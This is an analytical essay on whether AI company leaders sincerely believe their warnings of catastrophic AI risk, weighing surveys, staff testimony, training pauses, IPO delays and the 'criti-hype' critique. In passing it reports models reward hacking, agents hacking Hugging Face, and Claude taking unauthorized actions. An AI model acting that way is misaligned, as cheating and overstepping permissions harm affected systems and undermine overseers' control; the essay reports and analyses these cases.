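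Two colleagues who stayed supported him. Hubinger, whose estimate of over 10% within a decade came in reply to Coxon, also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That admission is harder to explain as marketing than the estimate is, because a company that sells itself on safety gains little when the person in charge of the problem says there is no plan yet to solve it.

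Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may worry more because of what they have seen at the company, but the pattern could also reflect whom Anthropic hired in 2021. Senior people have often been there longest, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Comparing senior and junior people who joined in the same year would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody has published such a comparison.

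Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon resigned. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of the systems they were building and felt trapped in a race, believing that if they stopped, less conscientious people would replace them. Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, and called for more independent evaluation. His new job gave him a personal interest in giving that advice, though he may equally have chosen the job because he believed in it.

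The leaders did not contradict any of this. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it. Anthropic later told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can get into legal trouble for omitting a risk but seldom does for including one.

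Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton were all worried enough to speak. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and one who thinks the fear is nonsense has little reason to say so on X and some reason to keep quiet at work. The testimony of these four shows that some senior staff at Anthropic are seriously afraid, but not how common that fear is there, and it is even weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta.

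### What AI researchers elsewhere believe

Surveys of AI researchers include people who did not volunteer a warning. In the largest, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. One question asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, summarises AI Impacts' results as showing that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

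Hubinger's estimate is therefore higher than the typical researcher's, but not an outlier. The survey also gives a reason not to take anyone's number literally. Other respondents were asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That narrower event can't be more probable, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. People seem to form these estimates on the spot when asked, and AI leaders probably do too.

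Field emailed a survey to 1,090 experts, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry staff (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
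| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. The statements are compatible, since someone can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. But a journalist could use the same survey to support two opposite headlines.

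Industry staff were the group most inclined to call the risks overstated. If working in the industry made people exaggerate the danger, industry staff should have been the least inclined to say this. But this is only slight evidence against the hype account. Field counted any engineer or researcher in industry, not just people at frontier AI companies, and at most 18 of them answered. Only about one in ten people replied to the survey, and those who did may care more about the subject than those who didn't. Most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship programme, which Field belonged to.

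Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried, and suggests that teaching them its basic concepts might help. Knowledge may well increase concern, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations.

### What a signature can hide

Even independent experts sometimes sign warnings they don't fully believe. In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist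 at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

The signatories worried about things other than extinction, including misinformation, more convincing fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of a few companies. They signed to get developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. One who did fear extinction, the software researcher James Koppel, thought even a 1% chance of it was a reason not to build more powerful AI.

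The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its bias. It still shows that a signature is a poor measure of belief, even when the signatory has nothing to sell. The extinction statement is harder to sign for reasons other than concern about extinction, since that is its only subject, but a signatory could still have mainly wanted governments to take notice.

### How a sincere belief can be convenient

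The belief that AI might kill everyone suggests that the people building it should stop. To justify continuing, they need to add that someone will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if they do it than if a rival does. These added claims are the convenient ones for them, and are also harder to check because they concern other people's intentions.

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and led an internal research team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that he still believes the company was founded on a sincere premise and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But Anthropic justifies advancing AI largely on the grounds that it distrusts the companies that would otherwise lead, so the more charitably its staff judge Altman and OpenAI, the less justification they have for their own work. Zarkesh thinks this gives them an incentive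 to stay pessimistic about competitors. He writes that he didn't grasp until he had left how much he had engaged in motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting arguments more easily when they support a conclusion one already wants.

Coxon noticed something similar, and told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help to justify pushing ahead. Both men have left, which gives them a reason to believe that leaving was right. But neither concludes that his colleagues were lying about their fear of AI, though that would have been a simpler accusation.

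The same reasoning appears at other companies. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Musk feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, and his co-founders then feared the same of Musk. According to Nolan, Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology, though personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also played a part. Musk then started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Only one of these companies can be the most careful, so most founders who reason this way must be wrong about their own. They could all still be sincere, but the result is that several companies are racing when there might have been only one.

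People who fear AI can also be motivated by money and status. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic around 2023, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there and that he now finds all over the San Francisco Bay Area. One signatory of the pause letter doubted that developers would let ethicists get in the way of a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to be the person who delivers AGI. The more dangerous AGI seems, the more important that person becomes, so someone who wants to matter has a reason other than profit to believe in the danger.

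Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, argues in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) that Amodei's worry is real but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". He says evolution left people torn between looking after themselves and serving their group, that life among strangers made the conflict worse, and that people cope by telling themselves they manage it better than they do. On this view, Amodei explains his motives the way he needs to in order to keep his self-image. That may be right, but it would apply equally to an AI leader who gave no warnings and to Goertzel himself, who has his own AGI projects. It explains why asking the leaders about their motives won't settle much, but it gives no way to tell how much of their worry is self-interest.

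### Why agreement among colleagues counts for less

Many of the people who fear AI most chose to work where others shared the fear. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. In 2021 he published a report that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He later raised the figure to over 10%, and then announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His belief came before the job at Anthropic, so the salary can't have caused it. But he and his new colleagues agree that AI is dangerous partly because people who disagreed didn't apply.

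They also influence one another after they arrive. Zarkesh writes that biases become "particularly hard to recognize" among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people estimate the same risk, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they all make the same mistake. Their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

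*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If *n* = 100 colleagues have uncorrelated views (*ρ* = 0), they count as 100 independent observers. They count as about nine if *ρ* is 0.1, and about two if *ρ* is 0.5. In the last two cases, adding more colleagues barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, all 5,000 of Anthropic's employees would count as no more than two independent observers. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero among people who read the same books, tested the same models and applied for the same jobs.

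Colleagues may also agree because they have seen the same facts. If ten researchers watched a model break out of a test, they have good reason to agree about it, but their ten accounts are evidence of only one incident.

This discount applies much more to whether AI is dangerous than to whether the staff are sincere, since people who adopt a belief from their colleagues still hold it. Outsiders are not fully independent either, because Hinton, Bengio and the researchers in the surveys have read many of the same arguments as the people at Anthropic. But they stand to gain different things, and they were not hired by a company that looks for people who worry.

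Outsiders are most useful for testing AI leaders' claims that their own company can be trusted to handle the technology safely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, shares Anthropic's concern about the technology. But he told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

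## Do the companies act as if the warnings were true?

A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone should be willing to give something up to prevent it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires about the same sacrifice whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that would require too much sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. The economist Michael Spence, who made the idea of signalling famous in 1973, used education as his example. Employers can learn something about a graduate's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find a degree harder to get.

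Most statements about AI's dangers are weak evidence of what the leaders making them believe. Such statements can annoy investors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to curb his talk of doom. But a leader who didn't believe his own warnings would annoy investors just as much as one who did, so their annoyance doesn't help outsiders judge whether a leader is sincere.

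### A worked example

Suppose a listener initially thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere (he believes his warnings) or strategic (he gives them for some advantage). The percentages in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the leader does | Sincere leaders who would do it | Strategic leaders who would do it | Chance that this leader is sincere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
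| Warns of the danger in an interview | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Accepts a delay that also suits the business | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Does not delay | 70% | 95% | 42% |

With even odds at the start, the last column is the sincere percentage divided by the sum of the two percentages. For the interview, that is 90/(90 + 80), or about 53%. The listener learns almost nothing, because most leaders would give the warning whether or not they were sincere. For the costly delay, it is 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%. Most sincere leaders would refuse the delay too, but a leader who accepts it is six times as likely to be sincere as insincere.

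The third row matters most for judging real cases. If a delay also saves money or avoids a bad market, strategic leaders are more likely to accept it, so it is no longer good evidence of sincerity. The fourth row shows that carrying on as usual is only weak evidence of insincerity, because many leaders who believe the warnings think they have a good reason to continue.

The example treats leaders as either afraid or calculating, though a real leader can be both. It also leaves open which belief led to an action. A company that halts a test after an accident may fear another accident without fearing extinction.

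### The halts in the summer of 2026

Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, and that smaller training runs and product work continued.

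OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would take roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, a tiny amount for a company that has raised more than $180 billion. The lost research time may well have cost more, but outsiders can't estimate that cost.

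OpenAI would have had reasons to stop even if it thought extinction was nonsense. Its models had attacked another business, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. OpenAI had also committed, in an internal policy called the Preparedness Framework, to pause development of any model that reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on the policy, although it was already rewriting it.

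OpenAI had another motive to pause, which was to keep its staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but said that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. The company's head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Keeping staff is a commercial motive, but it exists only because the researchers take the danger seriously.

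On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that after the July incidents it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, along with some tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills. Most of this work had resumed by then. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) set the two statements side by side. They are compatible, because the earlier one was about the models' growing abilities and the pauses were about unsafe training and testing environments. But a reader of the earlier statement could easily have concluded that Anthropic had paused nothing.

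Anthropic's delay in announcing the pause counts slightly in its favour, since a company that paused work to impress people would have announced it at once. But the announcement came soon after OpenAI had received attention for a similar one. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that they would lose customers.

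The same post describes earlier steps that are better evidence, because Anthropic took them before the break-ins became public:

- In February 2026 it threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards by cheating at a task instead of doing it.
- In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them and put those back only once its staff had fixed them.
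- That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

These steps presumably cost Anthropic some sales, though it gave no figure. But a company interested only in profit might have done much the same. A model that cheats is a worse product, and a thief who copied Anthropic's models would take its most valuable property.

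Most of what outsiders know about both companies' halts comes from the companies themselves. Each asked METR, the evaluation organisation, to review its incidents. That helps, but reviewing an incident is different from checking whether a company stopped training. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step and that the industry now needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

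### OpenAI's postponed share sale

On 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told Fortune's editor that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

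This looks very costly, since the sale could value OpenAI at $1 trillion, but there is good evidence that the company might have waited anyway. Altman also said that it felt no pressure to go public. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's finance chief was aiming for 2027, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. Ma writes that a top consideration was the share sale of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose stock had jumped and then tumbled. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, added that Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier sale at a lower price.

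OpenAI's finances gave it another reason to delay its IPO. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* points out that OpenAI was still spending more cash than it took in, while Anthropic's growth looked stronger, so investors might have valued OpenAI at less than it hoped.

For three years, Altman has given much the same safety reason for keeping OpenAI private, so he probably means it. In June 2023 he said he did not want to take the company public because he might one day have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). He has also told staff that progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for longer. The postponement is still weak evidence that he fears AI, because a leader who didn't would also have had enough reasons to postpone.

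In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) called the safety fears "deeply valid" but wondered whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. OpenAI's ordinary business did not slow down that week. Estrada (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that the day before the interview, OpenAI unveiled a version of ChatGPT for banks that runs on Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried the company in August.

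Anthropic faced the same safety concerns but sold its shares in November. If concern about AI was a good reason for OpenAI to stay private, it should have been a reason for Anthropic too. Anthropic could answer that the money helps a careful company remain among the leaders in AI, but OpenAI could have made the same argument.

### Anthropic's training delay

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security first, and wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong.

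Anthropic's six-week training delay is the strongest signal of the group because no accident forced the company to act. It also concerns a model that did not exist yet, which brings it closer to the danger Amodei warns about. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up about half its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

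But outsiders can't easily establish how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Outsiders could settle this if Anthropic published its earlier training schedule or let its embedded evaluators confirm the change.

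Saving cash is a popular explanation for the industry's new interest in slowing down. קאהאן (2026), in *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף*, a commentary on the Israeli news site Ynet, accepts that the dangers are real but also sees companies that are using up their money, under pressure from investors and keen to hinder competitors. The cash explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's delay very well, because the company has contracts to pay for computing power for years ahead, and postponing a training run doesn't cancel them. But it could use the spare chips to serve customers, which would reduce the cost of the delay.

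Reputation is a better alternative explanation, and Amodei gives evidence for it. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. If so, responsible acts bring benefits that offset part of what the company gives up, and a strategic leader who understood this would do some of them too. The delay also protects Anthropic's property, as its security work did in the spring.

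Amodei disclosed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, too late to affect the price at which it first sold its shares. But he is unlikely to have made the delay up, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them.

### Spending that points the other way

Both companies kept building bigger models and buying more computers to run them while they reported these halts. Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI's computing power had roughly tripled in a year and would probably triple again in 2026. Benzinga reported that he did not dispute a projection that OpenAI would spend $1.4 trillion on long-term infrastructure, and said only that the spending would take a very long time.

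Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the company would need about 13 years to bring in as much revenue as it has committed to spend.

Much of this computing power will be used to answer customers' questions and write their software, so the figure doesn't show how fast Anthropic means to improve its models. In another promise, Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". A company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars would find it very hard to stop, unless its contracts let it cancel. Leaders who thought they might have to stop would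 want to keep the cost of stopping low.

The commitments are therefore also a costly signal, and a much larger one than a six-week delay. They signal that Anthropic expects to sell a great deal of AI for many years. Amodei can expect this and still fear a catastrophe, since he estimates that AI will more likely than not turn out well. But someone who heard only his warnings would not guess how heavily he has bet on the good outcome.

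### Safety promises

A safety promise is good evidence that a company believes its own warnings only if breaking the promise would hurt the company. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

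The promise was more modest than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it bought later. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of one year's total is less than 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the year after that. OpenAI failed to deliver the promised amount even though it was a shrinking share of the company's computing power.

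OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought such changes showed investors and policymakers that AI companies would not let safety hold them back in economic competition. The deletion is weak evidence by the standard applied to warnings, because OpenAI gave up nothing by adding or removing the word.

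Anthropic also weakened a promise in February 2026. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promising to halt training unilaterally made little sense while competitors pushed ahead, according to Coinlive's summary of the interview.

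Kaplan's reason is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. By the time the company weakened its promise, the models were getting closer to the point where the promise might require a pause. Anthropic did slow parts of its work later in 2026, but the weaker promise let it choose when to pause and for how long.

OpenAI's conduct was worse in one respect, because it failed to keep a promise that was already due, while Anthropic changed its policy publicly beforehand. Neither company seems to have suffered much for this. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month it weakened its policy. This record is a reason to discount both companies' future promises, including OpenAI's promise to give evaluators employee-like access and Amodei's promise to stop.

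### The race defence

AI leaders say they keep spending on a technology they warn about because, if they stopped, someone less careful would build it.

Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it withdraws and 18% if it stays, because it is more careful than whoever would take its place. It then has reason to stay, even though 18% is a terrible risk. But its presence may also make its rivals hurry. If that adds four percentage points, the risk is 22% if it stays, and it no longer has that reason to stay. To justify staying, the developer has to believe that its caution lowers the risk more than its effect on the race raises it. It can't observe what would have happened without it, so it has to estimate both effects.

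A reader of the LessWrong post offered a version of the argument with a much larger gap between Anthropic and its competitors. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when another company does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, even if staying in the race sped it up and added almost 20 percentage points of risk. But this version rests almost entirely on a low opinion of Altman and other competitors, which Zarkesh and Coxon thought Anthropic's staff had a motive to hold.

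Amodei makes a different argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors feel pressure to copy them. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In the terms of the example, Anthropic lowers the risk from everyone's models as well as its own.

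Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This is a good objection, because it means that the Race to the Top may justify building frontier AI, but that being first needs a separate justification.

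Mowshowitz gives a mixed verdict on Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if everyone slows down but a company that slows alone falls behind. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, each player does better by racing even when it is certain that the other will slow down. Leaders who believed their own warnings would want to slow down if they could be sure that the others would too, which game theorists call an assurance game. This suggests that offering companies a slowdown that each could verify would test their sincerity better than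 asking them to stop alone. Sincere leaders should accept the offer, and strategic leaders who expected to win the race should find reasons to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want such an offer, but so far nobody has made one.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) rejects the race defence in its present form. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, with negotiations for an international slowdown to follow. Companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as needed to stay ahead. A company could still argue that it must not lose to China, but only after an attempt to reach an agreement.

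### "You don't need Washington's permission"

After Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, who has advised Trump, replied that the companies could slow down without the government's permission, according to Bolt's (2026) summary in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, a report on the conservative website Townhall.

Sacks's reply is largely right about the law. Competition law may stop rivals from agreeing on a common speed, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver, but it doesn't require any company to start training its next model on a particular date. The reply suited Sacks, who opposes the regulation the companies were asking for, but that doesn't make it wrong.

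The companies answer that if they slowed down alone, they would lose the lead to a rival or to China. Amodei's figures support the claim about rivals better than the claim about China. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, an American company that paused for two months could lose its place to another American company, but China would usually still be behind. China could take the lead only if all the leading American companies slowed down for much longer. Competition with China is therefore a reason against a long national pause, but a poor reason for one company to refuse a short one.

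Anthropic's conduct later supported Sacks's point. Eleven weeks after Bolt's report, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its training by six weeks on its own, without a waiver, a law or a treaty. The delay is also some evidence that his call for a slowdown was sincere. But it was short compared with the extra "year or two" that he had said in September could greatly reduce the risk, and he still wants the others to join a slowdown of that length.

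## Does talk of danger help to sell AI?

Anthropic gave up something of value when it delayed its training run. Talking about danger is much cheaper, and many critics think it brings in money. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The argument has three steps:

1. An AI leader warns that AI could do enormous harm, and listeners conclude that it must be very powerful.
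2. They assume that anything so powerful is worth a lot of money, so investors want a share of it and businesses worry about going without it.
3. They would rather buy from a company that takes the danger seriously, and the company that gave the warning looks like one.

Danger doesn't make a product more attractive to buyers when it comes from a defect, such as a car's faulty brakes. A warning that an AI model can find flaws in any bank's software suggests that the model is skilled, but a warning that it may deceive its owner is closer to a warning about brakes, because businesses want software that follows instructions.

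A very capable model won't necessarily attract customers. No lawful business wants help making a biological weapon, but a drug company might think a model with that much knowledge of biology would be useful in its laboratories.

A general warning also advertises every company's AI. If Amodei convinces a bank that AI is powerful, the bank may buy it from OpenAI. Anthropic gains more than its competitors only if the bank also believes that Anthropic is more careful.

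The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares AI leaders' warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales technique named in the 1970s. Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to found a rival computer maker, accused IBM's salespeople of using it on customers who were considering his machines. IBM's salespeople wanted customers to fear a competitor's product, but AI leaders also warn about their own. The comparison fits best when a leader presents his company as more careful than its rivals.

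### Criti-hype and Ng's incentives

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology. He mainly criticized academics and journalists who take a start-up's promises at face value and recast them as dangers. This leaves their readers frightened, but also convinced that the technology works.

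In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is extraordinarily good at getting people to buy things, a claim Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Facebook controls its users' minds is repeating Zuckerberg's pitch.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) applies the idea to AI systems that can never do what their makers claim, such as software for detecting criminality from a face. A campaigner who demands that emotion-reading software treat all races equally partly concedes that it can read emotions. Sharma wants critics to ask first whether a system works at all.

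Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, extended the charge of spreading hype to warnings of AI doom. An AI leader who gives such a warning is both promoter and critic. But the charge depends on what the technology can do, because people who repeat a frightening claim aren't spreading hype if the claim is true.

Andrew Ng gives a fuller account of who benefits. In The Batch, he lists five direct incentives to spread fear of AI:

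- **Burdening competitors.** Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their rivals, including developers of open-source models.
- **Raising money.** A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors.
- **Getting attention.** Frightening people is a cheap way to make them talk about a company.
- **Playing saviour.** A company can promise that its own AI will be safe, and a legislator can promise to protect voters.
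- **Selling compliance.** New safety rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies follow them. Ng saw such a conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB 1047, a proposed California safety law.

Ng attributes the investor pitch to only "a few" entrepreneurs and gives no figures for any of the five items on his list. The list shows that people can have something to gain from frightening others, but not how often this tactic works.

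### GPT-2: the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. Amodei co-wrote the paper describing it. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. Journalists wrote headlines calling the model "too dangerous to release", though OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

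It then released larger versions in stages. For three of them, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text.

| Released in 2019 | Size (parameters) | Credibility out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The full model was also barely more convincing than the version OpenAI had released in August, so withholding it for another three months probably prevented little harm.

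Some researchers objected from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and that others couldn't check its claims without the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model. They estimated that anyone could do the same for about $50,000 of computing, so a determined propagandist could have made a copy too.

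OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but it was right about the kind of harm to expect. People now use much better models to produce spam and fake articles cheaply. OpenAI's caution could have been sincere even if it was premature.

The evidence that OpenAI used talk of danger as marketing is mixed. OpenAI had no AI product to sell in February 2019, so it can't have been looking for customers. But the next month it created a company that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. GPT-2's fame may have helped OpenAI get that investment, though Microsoft had experts who could judge the technology directly and had little need to rely on press coverage.

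### Claude Mythos: the model that broke into networks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) adds that the model had found flaws in every browser and operating system. Anthropic argued that criminals could exploit such a model if anyone could use it.

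Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page document. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published such a document for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

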